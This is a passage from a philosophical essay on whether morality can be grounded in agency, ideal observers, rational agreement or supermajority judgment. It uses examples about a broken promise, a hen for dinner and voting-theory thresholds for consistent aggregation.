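| **Ana interferes** | 95, 50 | 55, 55 |

If Ana and Ben leave each other alone, each has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 55 per cent if both interfere. So agents do succeed more reliably in a world where none of them interferes, as Smith says. But whatever Ben does, Ana's chance is five points higher if she interferes. Only Ben's desire not to interfere protects her project.

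This gives Ana a good reason to want other people to have moral desires. It is less clear why lacking such desires herself would make her a worse agent, unless we should judge an agent by how things would go if everyone were like it. One of Smith's own examples of a goodness-fixing kind counts against this standard. He ranks parasites by how successfully they live off their hosts, not by how well they would do if they all showed restraint.

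Smith finds a similar gap in an argument inspired by Kant, which he sets out but does not endorse in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*. Its first claim is that any agent capable of governing itself does so in some possible world. It also needs the claim that any group of such agents could all govern themselves in the same world. This does not follow from the first claim, just as two runners may each be able to win a race although they cannot both win it. Smith's counterexample is an agent whose only final desire is to interfere with somebody else's self-government. She can succeed, but not in a world where her victim is self-governing.

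### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose is logically committed to granting others certain rights, and contradicts herself if she refuses. He does not claim that agents must want to help one another.

1. Ana acts for a purpose, so she regards that purpose as good, at least good enough to pursue.
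2. She cannot achieve purposes without freedom and well-being, by which Gewirth means the general conditions and abilities that successful action requires. So she must regard these as necessary goods.
3. She must therefore claim a right to them. If she denied having this right, she would accept that others may take them away, which conflicts with her view that she must have them.
4. Her ground for the claim is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
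5. Ben is also an agent with purposes, so she must accept that he has the same right.

The first two steps are plausible for almost any agent, including one with strange goals. Most critics reject the third. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. A burglar needs the householders to be out, but they do him no wrong by staying in. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that someone who claims no right does not, by that alone, give others permission to interfere with her. She may think no rule applies to either side and simply try to stop them.

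Gewirth's defenders can reply that the claim in the third step is made from Ana's point of view. She needs her freedom, so from her point of view, others ought not to take it. But then the fifth step shows only that, from Ben's point of view, others ought not to take his freedom, and Ana can agree with that and still take it. Christine Korsgaard made this objection to arguments of the same type in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that consistency may force me to admit that your humanity matters to you as mine matters to me, but not that yours matters to me.

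If the third step instead means that Ana's needs give other people a reason to leave her alone, the conclusion is a real duty. But the argument then assumes what it is meant to prove, that one agent's needs are a reason for another. Gewirth still has defenders, notably Deryck Beyleveld, who answered dozens of objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). But neither reading of "right" seems to support both the third step and the fifth.

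### Why be an agent?

Even if one of these arguments showed that agents must care about each other, someone could still ask, as David Enoch did in 2006, why anyone should mind falling short as an agent. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If told that its movements do not count as actions, the shmagent can answer that it is "perfectly happy performing shmactions".

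Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under agency, so playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all things an agent does. Second, we can consider whether chess is worthwhile without playing it, but considering whether agency is worthwhile is itself an exercise of agency, because weighing reasons is part of being an agent. Even someone deciding whether to end their own life is acting as an agent.

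Enoch also considered someone who takes part in agency only half-heartedly. Ferrero compares this to a person who pretends to play chess at gunpoint. They aren't really playing, but pretending is a deliberate action, so anyone who tried to pretend to be an agent would already be one. Some things are wholly indifferent to agency, but they don't ask for reasons, so nobody would owe an answer to a parrot that had learned to recite the shmagent's speech.

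This reply is strong for agency in Ferrero's sense, roughly the capacity to act for reasons and to ask for and give them. But he leaves aside whether any substantive norms follow from it. Smith needs agents to be subject to the standard of ideal agency, which includes the desires to help and not to interfere. Ana cannot step outside agency to ask whether to be an agent, but as an agent she can ask why she should care what an ideal one would want. A constitutivist who builds less into agency makes it harder to escape but can derive less morality from it.

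Lindeman replies on Smith's behalf that Smith does not have to make anyone care, because his separate theory of reasons already ties Ana's reasons to what her ideal self would want. Enoch, in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, is not satisfied with an answer that depends on what "reason" means. His complaint seems fair here, because a Humean can define reasons by an ideal self without the extra desires, and the dispute is about which ideal self to use.

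### How much morality would follow

If the argument succeeded, everyone would have reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do as they like, but Smith concedes that the content and relative weight of these reasons would be extremely vague.

Smith's argument explains why it is wrong to stand someone up better than it explains why it is wrong to cancel. If Ana goes to the concert without telling Ben, he waits with a van full of furniture, falsely believing that she will come, and Smith can explain what she has done wrong. But she received the offer on Friday. If she calls Ben that evening, he knows the truth and can look for someone else. She may still be failing to help him, or interfering with a plan he made because of her promise, but how much this matters compared with the concert depends on weights that Smith's argument does not include.

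The reason not to interfere with a choice someone is making now can also conflict with the reason to protect the capacities they will need later. Davis discusses someone who decides to take drugs that may damage their ability to think. He argues that not interfering should normally take priority. That would be close to what many people believe about adults who take risks, but it is a further claim about how much each reason should count.

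Dalsotto thinks the theory also implies duties that people do not have. A man is in love with a woman who goes to the cinema every Wednesday. One Wednesday he goes there to tell her, but she has stayed at home. She has disappointed a reasonable expectation, but has done nothing wrong. Smith could answer that she did not know about his expectation and had not created it, whereas the young man in Smith's own example had knowingly created one. But even if a friend had told her about the plan, she would still have been entitled to stay at home. The theory therefore needs an account of which expectations people are entitled to have, which is a moral question.

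Smith suggests that philosophers could make the reasons more precise by reasoning further from them, or that people could agree on social rules that fill in the details. Similarly, *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018) holds that agency commits us to negotiating with others and not to any particular conduct. If social rules or negotiation settle the details, much of what is right would depend on an agreement that people still have to reach.

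### An agent that counts sand

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. It wants the correct total, so it has no desire to believe any particular number, and the conflict in Smith's first step does not arise in its actual situation. It also has reason to preserve its memory and its ability to reason until it finishes the count, though only as a means, so it looks like an excellent agent so far.

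A child arrives with a bucket and starts carrying sand away. The agent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing the count correctly if it locks the child in a shed, but only 60 per cent if it lets the child play.

Gewirth would argue that the agent claims freedom for itself and so must grant the child freedom too. The agent can reply that it needs freedom but has never claimed a right to it. Ferrero could point out that the agent cannot escape being an agent. The agent can agree, since it is acting as one when it locks the shed.

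Smith would say that the agent's ideal counterpart wants the child left alone, so the agent has a reason not to use the shed. But Smith began with a standard on which good agents know their world and realise their final desires in it, and by that standard the agent does better with the child out of the way. To call the agent defective, Smith has to judge it by a counterpart with a second final desire, which overrides the first in his 2013 version. That counterpart would count sand only when counting interfered with nobody and nobody needed its help, so it might never count any.

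## What impartial, informed observers would approve

An agent that wants only to count sand can plan very well and still be a bad judge of whether to lock up a child. One remedy is to consider only the judgments of agents who are impartial, benevolent or reasonable as well as rational. But it is difficult to choose these agents without deciding beforehand what they will approve.

### Firth's ideal observer

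The best-known theory of this kind comes from Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). Firth started from the way people tell good moral judgements from bad ones. We distrust a judge who does not know the facts, stands to gain from the verdict or is furious with the accused. An ideal observer has none of these faults, and Firth gave it six traits.

| Trait | What it requires | When judging Ana's promise |
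|---|---|---|
| Omniscience about non-moral facts | Knowing every fact that is not a moral one | Knows how much Ben depends on her |
| Omnipercipience | Imagining all those facts vividly | Pictures Ben alone with the piano, and Ana missing the concert |
| Disinterestedness | No special concern for particular people or things | Does not favour Ben |
| Dispassionateness | No emotions towards particular people or things | Is not angry with Ana |
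| Consistency | The same reaction to the same act every time | Does not change with mood |
| Normality in other respects | Otherwise like an ordinary person | Has ordinary responses to what people do |

On Firth's theory, keeping the promise is right if every possible ideal observer would approve of it in the appropriate way.

Smith's fully rational advisor starts with Ana's own desires and improves them, whereas an ideal observer judges her from outside. Judging from outside helps with the case of the two parents whose children are drowning. Each parent wants their own child saved, but an observer with no child in the water could approve of both parents for trying. So observers can agree about conduct even when the people they approve of want incompatible things, although their agreement doesn't settle who should get the life-preserver.

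### Predicting an omniscient judge

Linda Zagzebski and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord have both raised the worry that, since nobody is omniscient, we could never find out what an ideal observer would approve. Sayre-McCord adds that people who tried to guess the observer's reactions would disagree just as they do now, so the observer would not give them a common standard.

Kawall replies in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that we only have to predict the observer's reactions, not share its point of view, just as people can learn how a bat will react without having echolocation. Nobody has offered a reason to expect an observer's opinion of a white lie to depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it conceivably might. As evidence, Kawall points to admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house in New York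 in 1933 to help the homeless. She knew a great deal about poverty, thought suffering mattered, and apparently didn't consider remote facts such as the motion of distant comets. An observer with even more knowledge and virtue would probably respond as she did.

This is a good answer to the worry about distant planets. But the inference from Day assumes that the observer is virtuous, which Firth's list does not require. Without that assumption, we could just as well predict the observer's reactions from those of a well-informed slum landlord. Kawall suggests a version with a virtuous observer, and accepts that it would need an independent account of the virtues.

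### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt was sympathetic to ideal observer theory, but in 1955 he objected that two observers could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently to the same act. Information and disinterestedness remove disagreements that come from ignorance and favouritism, but those that come from temperament or upbringing might remain.

Brandt had found a possible example during his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he described children who caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that few survived long. The adults he spoke to did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and thought that the Hopi might have a different basic attitude to animal suffering. The case is suggestive, but Firth requires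 an observer to imagine the bird's pain vividly as well as know about it, and someone can know about the pain without imagining it that way.

Firth replied to Brandt the same year. He can accept that ideal observers might disagree and still not be a relativist, because he calls a theory relativist when the meaning of a moral claim varies with the speaker. On his own theory, "this is wrong" means that any ideal observer would disapprove, no matter who says it. If only some of them would, the claim is false for everyone. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that a theory like Firth's can therefore account for genuine disagreement. Two people who argue about an act are arguing about how the same observers would react.

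Requiring every possible ideal observer to agree keeps the meaning of moral claims fixed, but it may make many of them false. If an act is wrong only when every possible ideal observer would disapprove of it, and permissible otherwise, then a single possible observer unmoved by cruelty would make cruelty permissible, much as a single mind with a trapdoor prevented unanimity among all possible minds.

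Firth might exclude that observer as abnormal. But if "normal" means typical of human beings, ideal observers may share common human prejudices. If it means having healthy moral responses, somebody has to say which responses are healthy.

### A hen for dinner

Suppose Ben serves roast chicken to four friends to thank them for helping him move. The hen had a good life on a small farm, and the farmer killed her painlessly. Ben's friends would have enjoyed a lentil stew nearly as much. Was it wrong to kill the hen for this meal?

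Suppose a farmer kills a hen to eat her, and Iris and Otto are both ideal observers by Firth's definition. They know how long the hen would have lived, and can imagine her days in the yard as vividly as the taste of the chicken. Iris disapproves because the farmer ended a life for a small pleasure, but Otto doesn't, because he cares much more about humans than about hens. Otto still counts as disinterested in Firth's sense, because Firth rules out attachments to particular individuals, and "human" is a general description. Nothing in Firth's definition shows that either observer is mistaken.

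Vivid imagination might lead them to agree in other cases. If the hen had spent her life in a cramped cage, Otto might be horrified once he fully imagined that life. But here they imagine the same pleasant life and painless death, and still disagree about how much the loss matters.

Perhaps the observers should also be benevolent. Campbell (2018) defends a theory like this, in which moral value consists in eliciting a suitable response from a spectator who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal. Suppose being benevolent means wanting others to fare well for their own sake. We still need to know how much the observer cares about each of them.

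Say that each of the four diners gets 2 more units of welfare from the chicken than from the stew, and that the hen loses 20 units by dying now. Let *w* be the weight an observer gives to a unit of the hen's welfare, compared with a unit of a human's. If nothing else matters, the observer approves of the killing when

4 × 2 > 20*w*, which means *w* < 0.4.

Iris sets *w* at 1, so for her a loss of 20 outweighs a gain of 8. Otto sets it at 0.1, so for him the loss counts as only 2. Both are benevolent, since both want the hen and the diners to fare well.

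The theorist could make benevolent observers agree by requiring them to give every creature's welfare equal weight. But much of the argument between vegetarians and meat-eaters is about whether a hen's welfare counts as much as a human's.

Observers who used equal weights could still disagree. Suppose the farmer will raise another hen only if he sells this one, and the new hen's life will contain 20 units of welfare. The total gain from the sale is then 28 and the loss is still 20. An observer who wants as much welfare as possible would now approve of the sale, but one who thinks that a new life cannot make up for taking an existing one would not. To make them agree, the theorist would have to write another moral view into the definition.

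Theories that select their judges by some admirable property face a central dilemma. Here, a property is thin if we can tell who has it, and explain why it matters, without relying on a moral view, and thick otherwise. Knowing the facts is the clearest example of a thin property. (Sobel used "thick" for what agents agree on, not for the property that qualifies them to be counted.) Judges with only thin properties may still disagree about the hen, but a property thick enough to make them agree may already include the answer.

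A property can be thick even when its definition contains no moral words. Benevolence, as defined above, is a psychological trait, but someone has to choose benevolent observers over malevolent ones. We could just as easily describe an observer who knew everything, had no favourites and wished everyone equally ill, and a theory based on its approval would make cruelty right. Most of us would reject that theory because we already think cruelty is wrong.

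### Gert's code for rational people

Bernard Gert tried to derive a moral code from rationality, but he meant something richer by "rational" than Smith did. His code is the one that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different conditions produce different moral theories, and that someone who thinks no code would meet this test under any plausible conditions is a moral sceptic. Universal acceptance is also not enough to make a code part of morality, since all moral agents might accept a code of prudence, such as one that requires people to look after their teeth.

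Gert's conditions allow people to rely only on beliefs that all rational people share, so nobody can tailor the code to their own wealth, talents or religion. The code must also be public, meaning that everyone it applies to can understand it and accept it without being irrational. Gert considers it irrational not to want to avoid death, pain, disability, and the loss of freedom or pleasure, unless one has an adequate reason.

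People who meet these conditions have grounds to put forward rules against killing, causing pain, deceiving and breaking promises, if only to protect themselves and those they care about. Putting forward a rule is different from obeying it, and Gert did not think immoral conduct was always irrational. Even the coherent Caligula might put forward a rule against torture, because he does not want to be tortured and cannot rely on the belief that he is emperor.

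An agent that counts sand and does not care what happens to itself afterwards would fail Gert's test of rationality. But his list of harms is plausible for human beings, and it is only moderately thick, since it includes a view about what is bad for people but not about what they owe one another.

A hen cannot put forward a moral code, so whether the code protects her depends on what rational people want, and they may want different things. Gert accepted that rational people could disagree about how to rank harms and about which beings morality protects beyond those who must follow it. His theory can therefore condemn breaking promises for fun and still leave more than one acceptable answer about eating hens. This will seem sensible to anyone who expects some moral questions to stay open, but it will disappoint theorists who wanted agreement to settle them.

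### Who "we" are

Lewis's theory of value contains no moral words. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. The ideal condition for valuing something is full imaginative acquaintance with it, which means imagining as completely as possible what having it would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* reports his suggestion that different goods may need different conditions, because it may be impossible to imagine several of them properly at the same time. If so, no one could imagine everything vividly at once, as Firth's observer does.

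Suppose Ana wants to know whether concern for hens is a value. She imagines caring about a hen as she now cares about a dog, and finds that she would want to care that way. Otto does the same and finds that he would not. Whether concern for hens is a value then depends on whom Lewis means by "we".

If "we" includes both Ana and Otto, concern for hens is not a value, because they are not both disposed to value it. If the same reasoning were applied to every subject on which people differ, few values would remain. If "we" includes only people disposed like the speaker, Ana can truly call it a value and Otto can truly deny it without contradicting her. Nolan (2021) says in *What Would Lewis Do?* that the size of the group may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

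Lewis was fairly relaxed about this. Nolan quotes him describing his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis also thought that perhaps nothing strictly deserves the name "value", in which case we may give the name to whatever comes closest. That is a reasonable way to treat a word whose ordinary meaning requires too much, but it means giving up the hope that Ana and Otto are disagreeing about a single fact.

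Deriving what people should do from a theory of value also takes a further step. Lewis did not think that people should always bring about as much value as they can, and Nolan guesses that he would have condemned someone who stole from friends and family to give to an effective charity, leaving them destitute. In letters to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991, Lewis distinguished trying to have a valuable trait oneself from trying to make it widespread. Ana might value being someone who keeps her word without wanting as many promises as possible to be kept in the world.

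### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is directly about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

In Ana's case, one principle would let people break promises whenever something more enjoyable comes up. Anyone in Ben's position can object that they would be left without help and could never rely on a promise. A stricter principle would sometimes make people in Ana's position miss a concert. That objection is weaker, so people can reasonably reject the first principle but not the stricter one.

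This resembles a requirement of unanimity, except that only reasonable rejections count. A man who rejects every principle that limits his noise at night has no veto, because his rejection is unreasonable. Scanlon therefore uses "reasonably" to rule out much of what Firth rules out by requiring information and impartiality, and critics have asked what entitles Scanlon to use the word.

Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, describes two versions of the complaint. One is that we must already know some moral facts to tell which principles people could reasonably reject. The other is that the theory gives us no new reason. If torture is wrong because nobody could accept a principle allowing it, and nobody could accept it because torture is agony, we could just say that the agony is the reason not to torture.

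Scanlon can answer that people object to burdens such as pain, danger and lost opportunities, and that we can recognise a burden without knowing what is right. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, stresses that welfare matters in this theory because people could reasonably reject an argument that gave their welfare no weight. *The Structural Competence of Contractualism* replies to both complaints by appealing to the ideal of justifying ourselves to one another. On that view, Ana has reason to keep her promise both because Ben will struggle with the piano and because she could not justify leaving him to it.

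Scanlon's theory also has consequences that other moral theories deny. In one of his examples, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. If the viewers' small pleasures could be added together, enough viewers would outweigh Jones. But Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, and no single viewer's objection to missing part of a match is as strong as Jones's objection to being left in pain. So the word "reasonably" does affect the theory's verdicts, although a utilitarian could fairly say that refusing to add up the viewers' pleasures is itself a moral view.

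The hen is a harder case, because she cannot accept or reject anything. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities among the problems that critics have raised for the theory. Scanlon considered letting trustees object on behalf of creatures that cannot speak for themselves. If the hen has a trustee, the trustee can object that the hen would lose her life, while the diners can object only that they would have to eat stew, so a principle allowing the meal looks easy to reject. If she has no trustee, no one can object on her behalf, and the meal is probably permissible. It is hard to see how to decide whether she gets a trustee without asking whether we owe hens anything.

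### Definitions that contain moral terms

A defender can accept that "reasonable" is partly a moral term, which makes the definition circular, and deny that this makes the theory useless. Many good definitions are circular. For example, we might say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. We learn from this that redness, unlike weight, depends on how things look, even though the definition would not teach the word to someone who had never seen a colour. In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), David Wiggins defended a similarly circular account of value as an explanation of how value and human responses are connected.

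The colour definition can also settle disputes, because we can identify normal observers without first deciding whether a particular tomato is red. We give people coloured tiles to sort, then ask those who sorted them normally about the tomato. A moral definition can work the same way if people who disagree about an act can still agree on who is reasonable. Iris and Otto might both trust someone who has been fair about money, listened to complaints and admitted her own mistakes. They could then learn something by asking her about Ana's promise.

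Iris and Otto are less likely to find a judge they both trust about the hen. Iris may think that a fully reasonable person would consider the hen's interests, and Otto may think it unreasonable to give up a good dinner for a bird. If so, each will accept only judges who share their view, and defining right action by what reasonable people approve will only restate the dispute.

Whether a definition can use moral terms also depends on its purpose. It can use them freely if it is only meant to show how ideas such as wrongness, fairness and justification fit together. But if agreement is meant to replace independent moral facts, each moral term in the definition has to be explained, and the agreement has to explain why something is wrong or unfair, rather than the reverse. If reasonable people reject a principle because it is unfair, the unfairness explains their agreement, and the agreement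 is only evidence of it.

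## How a supermajority standard behaves

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay about Roko suggested, but did not endorse, defining an act as moral if a supermajority of the agents who accept this definition consider it moral. The reader liked that these agents can't agree to disagree about an act, since they all have to go by the same count. A definition that contains moral terms can still be useful if people know how to apply some of those terms without it, but this one offers no such help, because its only moral term is the one it defines.

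### Counting opinions about the count

Suppose nine agents accept the definition with a threshold of six, and they are judging whether it is moral for Ana to keep her promise to Ben. If seven approve at first, the other two apply the definition, conclude that keeping the promise is moral, and approve as well. If only five approve at first, those five have to conclude that keeping the promise is not moral, and in the end nobody approves.

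If *k* agents approve now, the number who approve after applying the definition is

*f*(*k*) = 9 if *k* ≥ 6, and 0 otherwise.

Opinion is stable when *f*(*k*) = *k*, which happens only at 0 and 9, whatever the act is. If all nine agents approve of torturing Ben, each of them can count nine approvals and go on approving. If none of them approves, that is stable too. Ten unrelated acts have two stable states each, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, stable moral codes, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

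The reader who proposed the definition saw that a society could settle on approving torture. Another reader compared the idea to a calculator that calculates whatever it calculates. Such a calculator would be just as correct if it displayed 8 for 2 + 3 as if it displayed 5.

The agents' opening opinions select one of the stable states, so accidents in those opinions can have permanent effects. Suppose exactly six of the nine agents approve of keeping the promise, the minimum required, and one of them approves only because she misheard the question. Soon all nine approve. Had she heard correctly, only five would have approved at first, and soon nobody would have. Discovering the mistake later changes nothing, because the other eight still exceed the required six.

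Some things do depend on what enough people do. A banknote is money because enough people treat it as money, and the correct side of the road is the one other drivers use. This is acceptable for driving because either side would work, but hardly anyone thinks it would be equally acceptable to permit torture or to forbid it.

The obvious repair is to count only desires that agents formed independently of the definition. Someone who wants Ben to get some help will keep wanting it however many others approve, so the desires to be counted are fixed and the loop disappears. But this also removes the reason for counting only agents who accept the definition, since accepting it no longer affects what they want.

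The repair can also change the verdict. Suppose seven of the nine want Ana to keep her promise, three because they like Ben and four only because they believe that people ought to keep promises. If we leave out desires that rest on moral beliefs, only three remain, and the standard requires six. If we keep those desires, the act is right, but perhaps partly because the four are mistaken about what makes it right. They may think that God commands people to keep their word, or that promises bind us whatever anyone thinks, and the theory implies that both views are false. Better information would correct their mistake, but it might also remove their desire.

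### Rankings that go round in a circle

Even when desires are fully independent, the theorist still needs a way to combine them. Adler (2016) observes in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that philosophers who base moral facts on the preferences of many ideal advisers have given this problem no sustained attention. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in voting, and their results apply here.

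Suppose Ana can come and carry boxes, pay for a mover, or go to the concert and apologise. The nine agents form three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts Ben's needs first | Come | Pay | Apologise |
| Doesn't want Ana to miss the concert | Pay | Apologise | Come |
| Thinks that paying off a friend is insulting | Apologise | Come | Pay |

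Six of the nine agents prefer coming to paying, six prefer paying to apologising, and six prefer apologising to coming. So whatever Ana does, two thirds of them would rather she did something else. If an act is wrong whenever two thirds would choose some alternative to it, all three of her options are wrong.

If we compare two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons determines what Ana should do. Apologising wins if we start with coming and paying, coming wins if we start with paying and apologising, and paying wins if we start with apologising and coming.

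A higher threshold helps only while there are few options. With *m* options, take *m* equal groups and let each group's ranking be the previous one with its first choice moved to the bottom. Each option then beats the next with a share of

(*m* − 1)/*m*,

because only one group ranks the two the other way round. That is 75 per cent for four options, 90 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred.

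Counting dissents shows how high the threshold must be to rule out a circle. An agent with a consistent ranking can't agree with every step of a circle, so each of the nine must dissent at least once, giving at least nine dissents. With three options and a threshold of seven, each step can have at most two dissenters. That allows at most six dissents, so no circle is possible. In general, *n* agents can't produce a circle among *k* options if the threshold is above *n* − *n*/*k*. Several political scientists and economists proved versions of this in the 1970s. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that a threshold above this level is necessary and sufficient to guarantee, for any set of rankings, at least one option that no group large enough to meet the threshold wants to replace.

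But the number of options depends on how finely we describe them. If Ana can offer Ben any whole number of pounds from 0 to 200, she has 201 options, and the threshold has to be above 99.5 per cent.

### How similar the agents must be

Greenberg has a second result that is kinder to options that vary smoothly. It assumes that any mixture of two options is also an option, and that an agent who likes two options at least as much as a third also likes their mixtures at least as much as the third. If the options vary along *d* dimensions, there is always an option that no sufficiently large group wants to replace, provided the threshold is above

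*d*/(*d* + 1).

When the options vary along only one dimension, any threshold over half is enough to give a stable answer. Suppose the question is how many hours Ana should help, and the nine agents' favourite answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The middle answer is 3. Proposing more than 3 hours would displease the five agents whose favourites are 3 or less, and proposing less would displease the five whose favourites are 3 or more. So no majority wants to replace 3 hours with another answer.

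With two dimensions, the threshold must be above two thirds. If Ana can offer both hours and money, each possible offer is a point on a graph. Suppose one third of the agents want eight hours and no money, one third want £200 and no hours, and one third want her to give nothing. Their favourites are the corners of a triangle, and each agent prefers offers closer to their own corner. Moving any offer inside the triangle straight towards a side brings it closer to both corners on that side, so two thirds of the agents prefer the new offer. Two thirds will also prefer some other offer to that one, and so on without end.

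Real choices differ in many more respects than hours and money. Nine dimensions would already require more than 90 per cent.

Both of Greenberg's thresholds are set high enough for the worst possible pattern of preferences, and actual preferences may be better behaved. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, confirm that circles are possible at every threshold short of 100 per cent if preferences can be anything. They prove that 64 per cent is enough to prevent circles when voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar, which requires one restriction on each person's preferences and another on how preferences are spread across the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, extend the idea by showing when the average voter's favourite option is unbeatable at 64 per cent.

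The triangle shows why the spread matters. Suppose the agents' favourites fill it evenly instead of sitting at the corners, and consider the offer at its centre. A line through the centre, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle whose sides are two thirds as long. The smaller triangle contains (2/3)² or 4/9 of the agents, which leaves 5/9 on the other side of the line. No other straight line through the centre leaves more than 5/9 on one side. So no alternative can attract more than about 56 per cent of the agents away from the central offer. For an evenly filled region with *d* dimensions, the limit is

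1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*.

This rises with the number of dimensions but never exceeds 63.3 per cent, so 64 per cent is enough for any number of dimensions.

The rule therefore works when there are plenty of agents in the middle. This may well be true of opinions on how much help Ana owes Ben, but opinions on whether it is wrong to kill a hen for dinner may cluster at the ends. If the class contains every possible mind, the spread of opinion depends on a weighting that nobody has supplied. A theorist who uses the 64 per cent rule has to show that the agents are already fairly similar, and so can't rely on the rule to make up for their differences.

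An option can also be unbeatable without being the one most agents would choose. In some population, the offer at the centre of the triangle might be four hours and £50, and hardly anyone's favourite. It stays unbeaten because its opponents can't agree on a replacement. Someone who says an act is right when a supermajority would choose it can't count their disagreement as support for the offer.

### Back to unanimity

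Adler looks for rules that give moral facts a sensible structure. He assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, so if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* at least as good as *z*, *x* is at least as good as *z*. If every adviser prefers *x* to *y*, *x* is better, and if every adviser ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, *x* is at least as good. All advisers count equally, which is natural if their preferences ground the moral facts rather than providing evidence of them. How *x* compares with *y* depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

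If there are more than two options and the advisers might have any combination of rankings, only one rule meets all these conditions: *x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if every adviser ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

Requiring agreement from eight of nine advisers, though close to unanimity, can still fail to produce a usable ranking. For example, seven advisers might rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, while one ranks them *y*, *z*, *x* and another ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Eight then prefer *x* to *y* and eight prefer *y* to *z*, but only seven prefer *x* to *z*. By this standard, *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, but *x* is not better than *z*. These judgments don't form a cycle, but they can't be used as a ranking because they aren't transitive.

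The unanimity rule avoids the problem by leaving many options unranked. If eight advisers prefer kindness to cruelty and one prefers cruelty, neither is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. Adler finds that other rules, including majority voting, can remain viable if ideal advisers could never have certain combinations of rankings. But we are led back to the unanimity rule if we also require the same pattern of rankings to have the same result in every situation and add one more mild condition.

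The most disputed condition is that the comparison between *x* and *y* depends only on how agents rank those two. Without it, we could give each agent's first choice two points and the second choice one. Ana's three options would then get nine points each, and it would be reasonable to call them equally good. But suppose five agents rank the options *x*, *y*, *z* and four rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Then *y* wins by 13 points to 10. If *z* becomes unavailable and we score the two remaining options by first choices, *x* wins by five to four. Everyone ranked *z* below *y*, but whether *y* is better than *x* depended on whether *z* was available.

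### Majorities that contradict themselves

A theorist could drop rankings and ask the agents only which moral claims they accept. Suppose they now disagree about what Ana promised. Three think she ought to both carry boxes and clean Ben's old flat, three think she ought only to carry boxes, and three think she ought only to clean.

| Agents | She ought to carry boxes | She ought to clean | She ought to do both |
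|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next three | Yes | No | No |
| Last three | No | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds verdict | Yes | Yes | No |

A tutorial by Grossi gives the smallest example of this pattern, with one person in each row and the claims *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". Each person's views are consistent, but two thirds accept *p*, two thirds accept *q*, and two thirds reject "*p* and *q*". Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a general theory from puzzles like this in 2002, and Pettit calls the puzzles discursive dilemmas.

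Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out which thresholds prevent such contradictions. Let *z* be the size of the largest set of claims that can't all be true together, though any smaller selection from the set can. A single threshold for all claims guarantees consistency if and only if it is above

*n* − *n*/*z*.

The formula for circles applies here too, and counting dissents again explains it, because a consistent agent has to reject at least one claim in the set. The set here contains *p*, *q* and "not both", so *z* is 3 and nine agents need a threshold of seven. If a moral code contains nine rules and the agents also consider whether at least one of them is mistaken, *z* is 10 and the threshold has to be above 90 per cent.

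One could avoid contradictions at any threshold by taking the claims in order and letting earlier verdicts limit later ones, but the result can then depend on the order. Dietrich and List give the example of a government of three ministers. One majority denies that a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, another holds that the government should act against the country if and only if it has them, and a third wants to act. If the ministers settle the facts and the principle first, they conclude that they should not act. If they start with the decision to act and then adopt the principle, they must conclude that the country has the weapons. A committee can agree on an order, but nobody sets one for morality, and a theorist who says that general principles come first is making an ethical claim that the count of agents doesn't support.

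Raising the threshold creates another problem. If the threshold is seven out of nine agents, seven may accept *p* and seven may accept *q* while only five accept both. Under the theory, Ana then ought to carry boxes and ought to clean, but there is no verdict on whether she ought to do both. Dietrich and List show that once *z* is above 2, only unanimity guarantees that the accepted claims include everything that follows from them.

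Many claims also get no verdict because neither they nor their opposites reach the threshold. The last column of the table gives the chance of this for a single claim if nine agents each accept or reject it independently with equal probability.

| Threshold | Can accept *p* and *q* but reject "*p* and *q*" | Can accept *p* and *q* but not "*p* and *q*" | Chance of no verdict |
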